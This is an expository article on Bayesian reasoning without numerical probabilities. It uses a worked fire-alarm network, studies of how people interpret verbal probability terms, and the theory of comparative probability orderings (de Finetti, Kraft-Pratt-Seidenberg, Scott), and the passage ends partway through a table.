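# Qualitative and ordinal probability: Bayesian reasoning without numerical probabilities

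## Bayes' theorem in numbers, on a small network

Qualitative probability is the study of reasoning under uncertainty without numerical probabilities. Bayesian reasoning usually gives each proposition a number between 0 and 1 and revises the numbers by arithmetic as evidence comes in. Qualitative and ordinal schemes also revise beliefs in light of evidence, but they replace the numbers with something coarser, usually because the people who supply the knowledge have no reliable figures. Some schemes use only comparisons ("a fire is less likely than a false alarm"). Others use a short list of grades from "certain" to "impossible", orders of magnitude, or plus and minus signs on the arrows of a diagram. All of them replace the same numerical calculation, which a model with four variables is large enough to show in full.

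### Probability and conditional probability

A probability measures how strongly someone believes a proposition, from 0 for "definitely false" to 1 for "definitely true". In the lecture slides for their textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, Poole and Mackworth (2023) point out that these endpoints are only a convention and warn against reading a value in between as partial truth. There either is or isn't a fire in the building, and a probability of 0.01 describes the ignorance of someone who can't tell which.

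It helps to picture a list of possible worlds, that is, every complete way things could turn out, with a total weight of 1 spread over them. The probability of a proposition is the combined weight of the worlds in which it is true. Since a proposition A and its negation divide all the worlds between them, P(not A) = 1 − P(A). And since any second proposition B splits the A-worlds into those with B and those without,

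P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

This second rule goes by the name of reasoning by cases.

No comparable rule gives P(A and B) from P(A) and P(B) alone. *8.1 Probability*, in the textbook's web edition at artint.info, shows why with one toss of a fair coin. "Heads" and "tails" each have probability 0.5, but "heads and heads" has probability 0.5 while "heads and tails" has probability 0. The calculation therefore also depends on how the propositions bear on each other.

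Conditional probability supplies that. P(A | B), read "the probability of A given B", is the probability that A deserves once B is known to be true. Learning B strikes out every world in which B is false. The surviving worlds keep their relative weights, but those weights now add up to P(B), which is less than 1 unless B was certain already, so each must grow by the factor 1/P(B). Hence

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

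provided P(B) is above zero. Multiplying both sides by P(B) gives the chain rule, P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B), and the rule extends to longer conjunctions by adding a factor for each new proposition, conditional on all the earlier ones. The B in these formulas has to contain everything the person has observed. Someone who has both seen smoke and heard an alarm, and who conditions on the smoke alone, gets a correct answer to the wrong question.

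### Bayes' theorem

Let H be a hypothesis and E some evidence. "H and E" is the same proposition as "E and H", so the chain rule can break it up in either order: P(H | E) × P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H). Dividing by P(E) yields Bayes' theorem:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence. P(E | H) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis holds. P(H | E) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence.

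Bayes' theorem is useful because people tend to know the likelihood and want the posterior. An engineer can test alarms to find out how often they sound when there is a fire. It is much harder to estimate directly how often there is a fire when an alarm sounds because, as artint.info notes, that depends on factors such as vandalism in the neighbourhood. Bayes' theorem separates the alarm's reliability, which goes into the likelihood, from the building's fire-proneness, which goes into the prior.

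That leaves the denominator P(E), which hardly anyone knows offhand. Reasoning by cases provides it:

P(E) = P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H).

Updating a belief therefore takes three operations: multiplying along a chain of conditional probabilities, adding over cases, and dividing by the probability of the evidence. The division is needed to calculate how likely a hypothesis is, but not to rank rival hypotheses, since the denominator is the same for all of them.

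### What a Bayesian network stores

Listing the weight of every possible world becomes impractical with more than a handful of variables, because each extra true-or-false variable doubles the list. A Bayesian network, also called a belief network, avoids the list. It is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables whose arrows point to it, and each variable has a table giving its probability for every combination of its parents' states.

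The standard small example is a fire alarm network with four variables: fire, tampering (someone has interfered with the alarm), smoke and alarm. Xiang, Beddoes and Poole (2013), in *Can Uncertainty Management Be Realized In A Finite Totally Ordered Probability Algebra?*, reduced it from a larger model that D. Poole and E. Neufeld published in 1988. They describe it as the smallest network that has two competing explanations and lets evidence accumulate. Arrows run from fire to smoke, from fire to alarm, and from tampering to alarm. Its probability tables contain eight numbers.

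| Variable | Circumstances | Probability that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | (no parents) | 0.01 |
| Tampering | (no parents) | 0.02 |
| Smoke | fire | 0.9 |
| Smoke | no fire | 0.01 |
| Alarm | fire and tampering | 0.5 |
| Alarm | fire only | 0.99 |
| Alarm | tampering only | 0.85 |
| Alarm | neither | 0.0001 |

Four true-or-false variables make sixteen possible worlds, and specifying their probabilities directly would take fifteen numbers (the sixteenth follows, since they add up to 1). The network needs only eight because some arrows are missing. The missing arrow between fire and tampering represents the assumption that neither makes the other more or less likely. The missing arrow between smoke and alarm means that once somebody knows whether there is a fire, seeing smoke gives them no further information about the alarm. That would be a poor assumption for a smoke detector, but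 artint.info's *9.3 Belief Networks* makes clear that the device in the example is a heat alarm, which responds to the fire directly.

With these assumptions the chain rule shrinks to one short factor per variable:

P(fire, tampering, smoke, alarm) = P(fire) × P(tampering) × P(smoke | fire) × P(alarm | fire, tampering).

This gives the weight of any world, which is the product of its table entries, and the weights are enough to answer any question about the four variables. The probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is the total weight of the worlds that fit both, divided by the total weight of all the worlds that fit the evidence. In large networks, programs save work by moving common factors outside the sums, which doesn't change the answer. artint.info's *9.5 Exact Probabilistic Inference* explains this technique in detail. The arrows in this example run from cause to effect. They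 do not have to, but artint.info's *8.3 Belief Networks* notes that drawing them that way tends to keep a network small.

### Smoke, then the alarm, then both

Suppose a person sees smoke and knows nothing else. Reasoning by cases gives the probability of smoke:

P(smoke) = 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.009 + 0.0099 = 0.0189.

Bayes' theorem then gives P(fire | smoke) = 0.009 / 0.0189 = 0.48. Smoke is strong evidence of fire, but fire is still slightly less likely than not because fires are rare. The 99 per cent of occasions without a fire produce about as many cases of smoke as the 1 per cent with one.

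Now suppose the person hears the alarm and has no information about smoke. The alarm has two possible causes, so there are four cases to add up. The middle column below is the prior of each case times the chance of an alarm in that case. The last column is the middle column times the chance of smoke, which is 0.9 with a fire and 0.01 without.

| Case | Case and alarm | Case, alarm and smoke |
|---|---|---|
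| Fire and tampering | 0.01 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.000100 | 0.000090 |
| Fire only | 0.01 × 0.98 × 0.99 = 0.009702 | 0.008732 |
| Tampering only | 0.99 × 0.02 × 0.85 = 0.016830 | 0.000168 |
| Neither | 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.0001 = 0.000097 | 0.000001 |
| Total | 0.026729 | 0.008991 |

In the middle column, where only the alarm is observed, the two fire cases add up to 0.009802, so P(fire | alarm) = 0.009802 / 0.026729 = 0.37. The alarm rarely sounds when nothing is wrong, but tampering alone accounts for more than 60 per cent of all alarms, which keeps the probability of fire down.

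The last column gives P(fire | smoke and alarm) = 0.008822 / 0.008991 = 0.98. The order of the evidence makes no difference. Updating on the smoke first gives 0.48, and then updating on the alarm gives the same 0.98.

Smoke or the alarm alone leaves fire less likely than not, but together they make it almost certain. Before any evidence, the odds on fire are 1 to 99. Smoke is 90 times as probable with a fire as without one, so it raises the odds to 90 to 99. The alarm is about 57 times as probable with a fire as without one (0.9802 against 0.0171), so on its own it raises the odds to about 57 to 99. Neither clue alone fully offsets the rarity of fires, but when both are present, that rarity counts only once. The factors 90 and 57 multiply, because smoke and alarm are independent given the presence or absence of fire, and the odds come to about 52 to 1.

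So 0.98 cannot be calculated from 0.48 and 0.37 alone. A rule that took the larger of the two, or averaged them, could never give more than 0.48. The calculation uses the prior and the likelihoods, and much of the trouble with coarser scales arises because they blur these quantities.

### Explaining away

The same table gives the probability of tampering. After the alarm alone, the two tampering cases add up to 0.016930, so P(tampering | alarm) = 0.016930 / 0.026729 = 0.63, up from a prior of 0.02. After both alarm and smoke, they add up to 0.000258, so the posterior falls to 0.000258 / 0.008991 = 0.03.

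Smoke has no direct connection with tampering, so seeing smoke without news of the alarm should leave the probability of tampering at its prior of 0.02. Smoke matters only once the alarm has sounded. If there were then certainly no fire, tampering would be the only likely cause left, and its probability would be 0.99. If there were certainly a fire, the fire would explain the alarm, and the probability of tampering would be 0.01. This is below the prior because tampering makes this alarm less likely to go off in a real fire. The probability of tampering after an alarm is the average of 0.99 and 0.01, weighted by the probabilities of no fire and fire. Smoke shifts almost all the weight to fire, so the probability of tampering falls.

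This pattern is called explaining away. *A Constraint Propagation Approach to Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) describes it as "a prevailing pattern of human reasoning" and gives the example of a physician for whom evidence for one disease makes others less credible, even though a patient can have several at once. The two causes need not be connected beforehand, since the link between them comes entirely from their shared effect. Evidence against one cause also makes the other more probable. If the alarm sounds and the person checks and finds no smoke, the probability of fire falls from 0.37 to 0.06 and that of tampering rises from 0.63 to 0.94.

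Evidence for one cause of an observed effect can also raise belief in another cause. *Qualitative Propagation and Scenario-based Explanation of Probabilistic Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of flammable material and an ignition source, which cause combustion, and so smoke, when they occur together. Once someone has seen smoke, evidence of an ignition source may raise the belief that flammable material was present. Whether belief in the second cause rises or falls depends on the probability table for the shared effect.

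| Evidence | P(fire) | P(tampering) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Smoke | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| Alarm | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Alarm, no smoke | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Smoke and alarm | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The conclusions do not depend on hearing the alarm directly. A longer version of the network on artint.info adds an unreliable informant who reports that people are leaving the building, presumably because an alarm has gone off. Given the report alone, the probability of fire is 0.23 and that of tampering is 0.40. Given both the report and smoke, the probability of fire rises to 0.96 and that of tampering falls to 0.03.

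A scheme without numbers cannot return 0.98, but it can reproduce some of the pattern in the numerical results. At minimum, according to Xiang and colleagues, fire must be more probable given both smoke and the alarm than given either one alone. The numerical network goes further. Two moderate pieces of evidence together make fire nearly certain, while the probability of tampering, the most probable cause after the alarm, drops almost to where it began. Any substitute for the numbers, whether it uses grades, ranks or signs, has to be judged by how much of this pattern it recovers.

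## Deciding whether numerical probabilities are needed

The fire alarm network needs eight numbers, which a textbook author can make up. A working model needs far more, and someone has to be able to defend them. Most arguments for qualitative schemes start from that difficulty, although some critics object to numerical probabilities even when they are easy to get.

### The trouble with getting numbers

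A true-or-false variable with k true-or-false parents needs 2^k numbers in its table. The alarm has two parents and needs four, while a variable with ten parents would need 1,024. Nobody has seen enough cases to fill in most of those rows from experience. Henrion, Provan and colleagues (2013), in *An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning*, describe a long-standing complaint that Bayesian methods need many numbers, which are hard to assess and vulnerable to biases of judgement.

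Numerical modellers have a partial answer, the noisy-OR. For each cause, the expert gives one number, the probability that this cause produces the effect when the other causes are absent. A formula then fills in the rest of the table by assuming that the causes act independently. Ten causes need ten numbers, plus one for causes the model leaves out. Henrion and colleagues used this shortcut in a network for diagnosing a car that won't start. But the noisy-OR doesn't fit every table, because under it a second cause can never make the effect less probable. In the fire network, it would therefore give the alarm a probability above 0.99 when fire and tampering occur together, whereas the actual figure is 0.5.

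Some experts won't give any numerical probabilities. Xiang and colleagues found this when they set out to build a diagnostic program for EEGs, which are recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The specialists they consulted said that they used no numbers, only a small set of terms such as "likely" and "possibly". The team therefore looked for a way to reason with those terms directly, hoping that this would make the specialists' knowledge easier to collect and the program's explanations easier to understand. They also wanted any two grades of probability to be comparable, because a program that chooses among competing diagnoses has to rank them.

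The EEG specialists' reluctance is common. *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (Wallsten and Budescu, 1995) describes a survey of 442 students in which 65 per cent preferred to express probabilities to others in words, but 70 per cent preferred to receive them as numbers. About a third of the students held both preferences. They found words easier and more natural to use and numbers more precise to receive. A program that uses words for both input and output therefore suits the expert who builds it better than the person who acts on its output.

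Supporters of rough inputs also have arguments that don't depend on people's reluctance to give numerical probabilities. According to Henrion and colleagues, they can argue that results based on less specific inputs are more robust, that people can follow the reasoning more easily, and that the computation may be faster. The claim about speed is the weakest, because an early analysis suggested that reasoning with orders of magnitude is in general as hard as reasoning with ordinary probabilities. That leaves only a modest saving from doing arithmetic on small whole numbers.

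The claim about robustness is better, as the fire network shows. Smoke is more probable with a fire than without one, so seeing smoke raises the probability of fire whatever the prior, as long as fire was neither certain nor impossible to begin with. The numerical answer of 0.48 is much less robust because it depends on the prior of 0.01. It drops to 0.08 with a prior of 0.001 and rises to 0.91 with a prior of 0.1. An engineer who is unsure of the prior can therefore trust the direction of the change but not the figure. However, knowing only that smoke makes fire more probable, the engineer can't tell whether the probability is 0.08 or 0.91.

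### Invented figures and missing comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, objects to numerical probabilities that have no basis. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, on the site Read the Sequences, he recalls a speaker at a conference on global catastrophic risks who discussed the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. The speaker estimated at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the safety analysis contained an error and, if it did, at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that the machine would destroy the world. Multiplying these gives at least a one in a million chance that it would do so.

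Yudkowsky accepts that the analysis might be wrong, but he rejects the two figures because they came from no data or calculation. He suspects they would have been the same whatever physicists had published. Such figures give shaky reasoning an air of authority. They also create the impression that one more physics paper could settle the matter, even though the speaker could always reply that the new paper might be wrong too. He advises that "Numbers should come from numbers". Someone with only a gut feeling may do better to use it directly, the way a baseball player catches a ball without computing where it will land.

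He doesn't treat intuition as an exception to probability theory, and he concedes that almost any numerical foundation is likely to be better than a vague feeling. Putting a feeling into figures can also help people spot inconsistencies, such as rating "A and B" as more probable than A alone. He finds an inconsistency in his own views. A device with a known one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world would alarm him more than the collider does, yet he doubts that he could make a million statements as confident as "the collider will not destroy the world" and be wrong only about once. He doesn't resolve the conflict, but he could find it only by trying out numbers, which is a decent reason to write them down even for someone who doesn't trust them.

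Aleliunas (2013), in *A Summary of A New Normative Theory of Probabilistic Logic*, credits John Maynard Keynes with the suggestion that people should record statistical knowledge only in statements of the form "A given B is at least as probable as C given D". B. O. Koopman studied the idea in more depth in 1940. Their ordering is partial, so it leaves some pairs of propositions unranked.

Being unable to say which of two things is more probable differs from judging them equally probable. Suppose someone can't say whether a fire in the building tonight is more or less probable than a disputed manuscript being authentic. If the two were exactly equally probable, any small piece of evidence for a fire, such as news that the wiring is old, would make the fire the more probable of the two. But the person may hear about the wiring and still be unable to say. Anyone who thinks this reaction can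 be reasonable has to give up numerical probabilities in such cases, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

Verbal grades have the same problem, because "likely", "possible" and "unlikely" also form a single ranking. Different reasons for dropping numbers therefore favour different replacements. Reluctant experts need a short list of grades, and Xiang and colleagues insisted that any two of their grades be comparable. Keynes's view calls for comparisons alone and allows some pairs to be left unranked. The usual reply to Keynes is that people have to act. Wallsten and Budescu are right that "one can have imprecise opinions but cannot take imprecise actions", but choosing between two precautions doesn't reveal which danger is more probable.

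### Replies in defence of numbers

A person can refuse to name a number and still accept probability theory. Henrion and colleagues point out that the axioms of decision theory assume only that people can put events in order of probability and outcomes in order of desirability. Numbers can then be derived from the ordering. Suppose a caretaker won't give a figure for the probability of a fire but will compare it with drawing a marked ball from a bag of 1,000. She thinks a fire is more likely than drawing a marked ball if 5 are marked, and less likely if 20 are. Her probability then lies between 0.005 and 0.02. Further comparisons would narrow the range until she could no longer say which event was more likely.

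Whether to drop numbers and whether to drop probability theory are separate decisions, but people often treat them as one. Many critics of numerical probabilities turned to other systems, such as fuzzy logic. Henrion and colleagues reply that signs and orders of magnitude already provide a qualitative method that agrees with the axioms of probability.

Other defenders think that people should state explicit numbers even when they have to guess. Two engineers who both call a fire "unlikely" may have 0.2 and 0.001 in mind and not notice the difference. If they gave figures, they would see the gap and could work out whether they disagree about how often fires start or about how good the alarm is. Numbers also make it possible to score forecasts. If a forecaster says "70 per cent" on a hundred occasions, anyone can check whether about seventy of the events happened. People can't check "likely"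 this way until they agree on what range it covers.

This answers the charge of false precision well when similar cases recur, as with alarms, weather and medical diagnoses, because outcomes will expose a forecaster who invents figures, and the forecaster can then improve. It doesn't work well for the collider, because there will never be a hundred such machines whose outcomes could be counted.

### How people read probability words

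Sherman Kent, who served on the Board of National Estimates in US intelligence, learned by accident how imprecisely words convey probability. In March 1951 an official estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". According to Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability*, a State Department official asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65:35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had read it as much lower. Kent then asked his fellow Board members, who had all agreed to the wording, and their answers ranged from 20:80 to 80:20.

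With a colleague, Max Foster, he drew up a list of standard phrases. They first tried eleven and decided that the distinctions were too fine for the evidence. Their second attempt had five grades between certainty and impossibility:

| Phrase | Chance | Margin either way |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | about 6 points |
| Probable | 75% | about 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | about 10 points |
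| Probably not | 30% | about 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | about 5 points |

Kent reserved "possible" for matters on which analysts could give no odds, and wanted nobody to put an adjective in front of it. Colleagues he called "poets" resisted, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary.

A survey in the same intelligence community showed which words had a settled meaning. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, collected answers from 240 analysts and 63 policy officers. The analysts rated 41 expressions in steps of ten percentage points. Wark counted a consensus when at least 70 per cent of answers fell within ten points of the most common one, and 16 expressions met that standard. For "probably", 90 per cent of analysts gave answers close to 75. Agreement was only 53 per cent for "possibly" and 49 per cent for "serious possibility". The policy officers, who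 had to act on the estimates, tended to assign the words lower probabilities than the analysts did.

People differ in the phrases they use for probabilities, and each person's phrases are also vague. In one experiment that Wallsten and Budescu review, 20 people used 111 different phrases to describe 11 probabilities shown as spinners. In *Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms*, Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues (1986) asked people for the lowest and highest probability that "possible" could stand for. The typical gap between one person's two answers was more than 0.5.

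Even when a probability word has an official definition, people may interpret it differently in different contexts. US weather forecasters may use "chance" in rain forecasts only for probabilities from 0.3 to 0.5. When Wallsten and his co-workers asked forecasters about the same word in medical settings, the forecasters took it to mean 0.39 on average for a twisted ankle being sprained, which is common, and 0.18 for severe effects from a flu shot, which are rare. A qualitative network that stored one grade for both would lose this roughly twofold difference, which is as large as the one between the priors of fire and tampering.

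In a recent example, Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked 335 users of Scottish avalanche forecasts what "possible", "likely" and "very likely" meant for the chance of triggering an avalanche. Their paper, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, reports average answers of 35, 59 and 79 per cent, but individual answers varied enormously. The researchers also asked 19 of Scotland's 24 professional forecasters how many slopes out of 100 would avalanche. For "likely", the forecasters' answers ran from 8 to 64, and ten of them said 50 or fewer. Ebert and colleagues suggest that, where an avalanche could kill, some forecasters may think even a 10 per cent chance too high to call "unlikely". If so, their words mix the probability of an event with its severity, which Bayesian decision theory keeps separate.

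However, *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), a study of language models, cites an earlier synthesis of 20 studies covering 52 expressions, which found broad agreement between populations on most of them, with "possible" as the exception. Both findings can hold, because groups can have similar averages while their members disagree. The Scottish professionals' averages also rose in the expected order, from 23 to 48 to 72. As a group, people agree much more on the order of the words than on the probabilities they express.

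Using words also doesn't seem to make an individual's own reasoning worse. Wallsten and Budescu describe an experiment in which people judged which of two sources had produced some data, using words in one session and numbers in another. The judgements were about equally good. Problems arise when someone else has to interpret the words.

The most effective way found so far to reduce misreadings of verbal probabilities is to print the numbers beside them. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Wintle, Fraser and colleagues showed 924 people eight statements from US intelligence reports, containing phrases such as "very unlikely". One group saw only the words, another saw the official numerical range in brackets after each phrase, and two more could look up the range by clicking a link or hovering over the phrase. Participants gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought each phrase was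 meant to convey. Their ranges overlapped with the official ones by an average of 32 per cent with words alone and 66 per cent with the range in brackets. Letting people look up the range helped much less than printing it.

In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested how people in 25 samples from 24 countries understood the verbal probability terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The panel uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90 per cent. According to Fordham University, most participants took it to mean around 70 per cent, and adding the numbers to the terms helped considerably.

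### Matching the scheme to the question

Whether these losses matter depends on what someone wants to know.

A comparison is enough to tell whether a piece of evidence raises or lowers a probability, as in the smoke and fire example. Signs on the arrows of a network record only this direction, so they cannot show the overall effect when clues conflict. If the alarm sounds and there is no smoke, the alarm makes fire more probable and the absence of smoke makes it less probable. We need the relative strength of the two clues to tell that fire ends up more probable (0.06) than it was at the start (0.01).

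The order of the probabilities is sometimes enough to show which hypothesis ranks first. Suppose the alarm sounds and the person has no news of smoke. Tampering has a higher prior than fire (0.02 against 0.01), but an alarm is more probable given fire (0.98) than given tampering (0.85), so order alone can't settle the ranking. Tampering comes first because its twofold advantage in the prior outweighs fire's small advantage in the likelihood. Once the person also sees smoke, rough orders of magnitude are enough to put fire first, because the alarm and smoke together are 68 times as probable given fire as given tampering.

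Deciding how large a stake is justified requires an estimate of how large the probability is. Suppose a person who has seen smoke can keep $30 or spend it on a ticket that pays $100 if there is a fire and nothing otherwise. The ticket is worth buying, on average, if the probability of fire is above 0.3. One engineer puts the prior at 0.01, so her posterior is 0.48 and the ticket gains her about $18 on average. Her colleague puts the prior at 0.001, so his posterior is 0.08 and the ticket loses him about $22 on average.

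The two engineers agree that fires are rarer than tampering and that smoke makes a fire more probable. They also agree that, after the smoke, fire is more probable than tampering but still less probable than no fire. They can't decide whether to buy the ticket from these comparisons alone. She should pay at most about $48 for it, and he should pay at most about $8.

At some prices they don't need to resolve the difference, since both should buy at $1 and refuse at $60. The size of the probability matters when the price is between $8 and $48, but even then they only need to decide whether fire is more or less likely than drawing one of 30 marked balls from a bag of 100. This is a comparison, but it requires someone to have counted the balls.

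## Comparing events without any scale

Without the bag of marked balls as a scale, the caretaker can still compare events with one another. She may judge, for example, that a fire tonight is less likely than a false alarm. Theorists call an ordering of events by "at least as likely as" a comparative probability. It contains no numbers, but some assignment of numerical probabilities should give the same ordering. Mathematicians took several decades to work out what conditions this requires.

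### De Finetti's axioms

The usual setting is a finite list of outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. An event is a set of outcomes, so {1, 3} is the event that outcome 1 or outcome 3 happens. Five outcomes give 32 events, including the impossible event, which contains no outcomes, and the certain event, which contains them all.

In 1931 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed axioms for ordering events. According to Regoli (1998), in *Comparative Probability Orderings*, later axiomatic theories take them as their starting point. In a slightly modernised form they are:

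1. Any two events are comparable. Either A is at least as likely as B, or B is at least as likely as A, or both, in which case they are equally likely.
2. If A is at least as likely as B, and B is at least as likely as C, then A is at least as likely as C.
3. Every event is at least as likely as the impossible event, and the certain event is more likely than the impossible one.
4. If C shares no outcome with A or with B, then A is at least as likely as B exactly when "A or C" is at least as likely as "B or C".

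The fourth axiom is additivity. Suppose the caretaker thinks her next call-out is more likely to be for a leak than for a fire. She must also think that "a leak or a break-in" is more likely than "a fire or a break-in", because the break-in adds the same amount to both sides.

Any ordering that comes from probabilities satisfies all four axioms. De Finetti asked whether, conversely, every ordering that satisfies the axioms agrees with some probability measure P, meaning that A is ranked at least as likely as B exactly when P(A) ≥ P(B). He proved that it does, and that the probabilities are unique, if the person can also compare her events with a set of equally likely ones that she can divide as finely as she likes, such as draws from a bag with enough balls.

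Snow (2005), in *Ordinal Subjective Foundations for Finite-domain Probability Agreement*, recounts that de Finetti was dissatisfied with using imaginary bags or coins. He held that all probabilities are personal judgements, and these extra events bring in something that looks like an objective chance. He dropped them in a 1949 reply to the mathematician George Polya, who thought numbers should play little part in modelling belief. De Finetti conjectured that the axioms alone were enough for any finite list of outcomes.

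### An ordering that no numbers fit

Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959. Their counterexample has five outcomes and includes these four comparisons:

| Less likely | More likely |
|---|---|
| {4} | {1, 3} |
| {2, 3} | {1, 4} |
| {1, 5} | {3, 4} |
| {1, 3, 4} | {2, 5} |

If p1 to p5 are the probabilities of the five outcomes, the left and right columns both add up to 2p1 + p2 + 2p3 + 2p4 + p5. No numbers can fit all four lines, because this sum would then have to be smaller than itself.

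Someone could hold these four opinions and still obey the axioms. To show this, we give outcomes 1 to 5 the weights 5, 10, 7, 12 and 14. The two sides of each line then have equal total weight (12, 17, 19 and 24 respectively). We rank all 32 events by total weight, with heavier events more likely. Any two events that tie are the two sides of one of the four lines, sometimes with the same extra outcomes added to both, and we break the tie as in the table. Additivity holds because adding the same outcomes to both events changes neither the difference in weight nor the way we break the tie. Transitivity holds because no three events have the same weight.

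Someone who held these four opinions would have trouble noticing the problem, since any three of them are compatible with probabilities. For example, the weights 6, 10, 7, 12 and 12 satisfy the first three lines and fail only the fourth.

The failure is mild in one respect, because the weights 5, 10, 7, 12 and 14, divided by their total of 48, never reverse a comparison in the ordering and only turn some strict comparisons into ties. Regoli says that such a measure "almost represents" the ordering. But Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also constructed an ordering on six outcomes that satisfies the axioms and that no measure even almost represents.

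### Scott's cancellation condition

Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found a condition that, added to the basic axioms, guarantees that some assignment of probabilities matches the ordering when there are finitely many outcomes. Dana Scott gave it a simpler form in 1964. His cancellation condition compares two lists of n events, A1 to An and B1 to Bn. The lists are balanced if every outcome appears in as many events of the first list as of the second. For balanced lists, if each event from A1 to An−1 is at least as likely as the B event with the same number, then Bn must be at least as likely as An.

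Every probability measure satisfies the condition. Balanced lists have the same total probability, so if the first list's event is more probable in some pairs, it must be less probable in at least one other. In the counterexample, outcomes 1, 3 and 4 each appear twice in both columns, and outcomes 2 and 5 each appear once. The columns are therefore balanced, yet the right-hand event is more likely in every row.

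De Finetti's second and fourth axioms are special cases of the same condition. Applying cancellation to the balanced lists (A, B, C) and (B, C, A) gives transitivity. Applying it to ("A or C", B) and ("B or C", A) gives additivity.

The condition is also sufficient, which Ibeling, Icard and colleagues (2023) trace to linear algebra in *Probing the Quantitative—Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning*. An ordering of events is a set of linear inequalities in the unknown probabilities. If these have no solution, some of them, each repeated a whole number of times, add up to a contradiction, as the four lines do. The two sides of that sum are balanced lists that break Scott's condition, so an ordering that satisfies the condition has a solution.

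The drawback is that the condition is an endless series of conditions, one for each length of list, though any particular case needs only some of them. For an ordering without ties on n outcomes, testing lists with at most n + 1 different comparisons is enough. But for every m from six upwards, some ordering on m outcomes passes all the tests with up to m − 2 different comparisons and fails one with m − 1. Ibeling and colleagues use this result, due to Peter Fishburn, to prove that no finite set of axiom schemes captures comparative probability unless the logic also has a stronger rule of inference.

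Scott also did not say why anyone should care how often an outcome appears in a pair of lists. Snow gives a reason based on bets. For each of the four rows, the person in the counterexample chooses between a ticket that pays $1 if the left-hand event happens and one that pays $1 if the right-hand event happens. She picks the right-hand ticket every time and expects her four tickets to pay more than the four she turned down. But both sets pay $2 if outcome 1, 3 or 4 happens and $1 if outcome 2 or 5 happens. Her only fault is preferring one set of tickets to another that always pays the same. She loses no money, so this argument is milder than a Dutch book, the usual argument for probability, in which a person accepts bets that lose money whatever happens.

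Snow wanted a repair that relied on how beliefs feel to the person who holds them, so he added comparisons of differences. Someone may judge that outcome 4's lead over outcome 3 in probability is greater than outcome 2's lead over outcome 1, which is equivalent to judging {1, 4} more likely than {2, 3}. Rewritten this way, the four lines form a circle. The probability of outcome 1 exceeds 4's lead over 3, which exceeds 2's lead over 1, which exceeds the lead of {3, 4} over 5, which exceeds the probability of outcome 1. Someone who requires these comparisons to be transitive will notice the problem. However, she has to be able to judge differences between probabilities, which is a lot to ask of someone who won't give numbers.

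### Letting comparisons add

Delgrande, Renne and Sack (2019), in *The Logic of Qualitative Probability*, begin by objecting that earlier logics obscured the principle they depended on. Krister Segerberg in 1971 and Peter Gärdenfors in 1975 had both turned Scott's condition into a logical axiom, which Segerberg himself called "formidable". The axiom needed a separate scheme for each length of list, and the formula for a list of m events had more than 2^m parts.

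Delgrande and colleagues compare lists of events instead of single events. Their logic can express that the probabilities of A and B add up to no more than those of C and D. When A and B exclude each other, the list (A, B) has the same probability as "A or B". When they overlap, the list counts the overlap twice, while "A or B" counts it once. With these comparisons, a finite set of axiom schemes is complete for finite sets of outcomes, and combining the four lines of the counterexample gives a contradiction.

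The added power brings numbers back in, because a list can contain the same event several times. If ten copies of "fire" are at least as likely as three copies of the certain event, the probability of fire is at least 0.3, which is the figure the two engineers needed to decide on the $100 ticket. Ibeling and colleagues show that for any two different probability measures, some comparison of sums is true under one and false under the other. For example, the bare ordering of A and "not A" is the same whether A has probability 2/3 or 3/5, but A is exactly as likely as two copies of "not A" only if its probability is 2/3.

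Comparisons alone are usually compatible with many probability measures. According to Regoli, an ordering on n outcomes, all with positive probability, determines their probabilities only if it contains n − 1 independent ties between events that share no outcome. For example, if there are three outcomes, 1 and 2 are equally likely, and {1, 2} is as likely as {3}, the probabilities must be 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. People seldom judge that many pairs of events to be exactly equally likely.

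They seldom compare every pair of events either, although the first axiom requires it. Regoli notes that most reported cases of reasonable people breaking de Finetti's axioms seem to come from this requirement. The repair works without completeness. A partial list of comparisons agrees with some measure unless some of them, at least one strict, add up to a contradiction in the way the four lines do. From a consistent partial list, a program can work out which other comparisons follow and the lowest and highest probability each event could have. This is probably the most usable part of the theory for an engineer with a dozen firm opinions.

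### Updating a complete ordering

A complete ordering of events already contains the comparisons needed to update on evidence E. A is at least as likely as B given E exactly when "A and E" is at least as likely as "B and E", because dividing both probabilities by P(E) doesn't change their order.

In the fire network, someone with a complete ordering of events who hears the alarm compares "tampering and alarm" with "fire and alarm" and finds tampering more likely (0.0169 against 0.0098). If she also sees smoke, she compares "tampering, alarm and smoke" with "fire, alarm and smoke" and finds fire more likely (0.0088 against 0.0003). The ordering also shows that the two clues reinforce each other, because fire is more likely than no fire only when both are present.

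That depends on the probability crossing a half. In general, a complete ordering can't tell whether a piece of evidence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. Ibeling and colleagues give three measures that show this. Each column of the table divides 36 equal parts among the four combinations of a hypothesis H and some evidence E:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and E | 25 | 27 | 23 |
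| H without E | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| E without H | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 | 1 |
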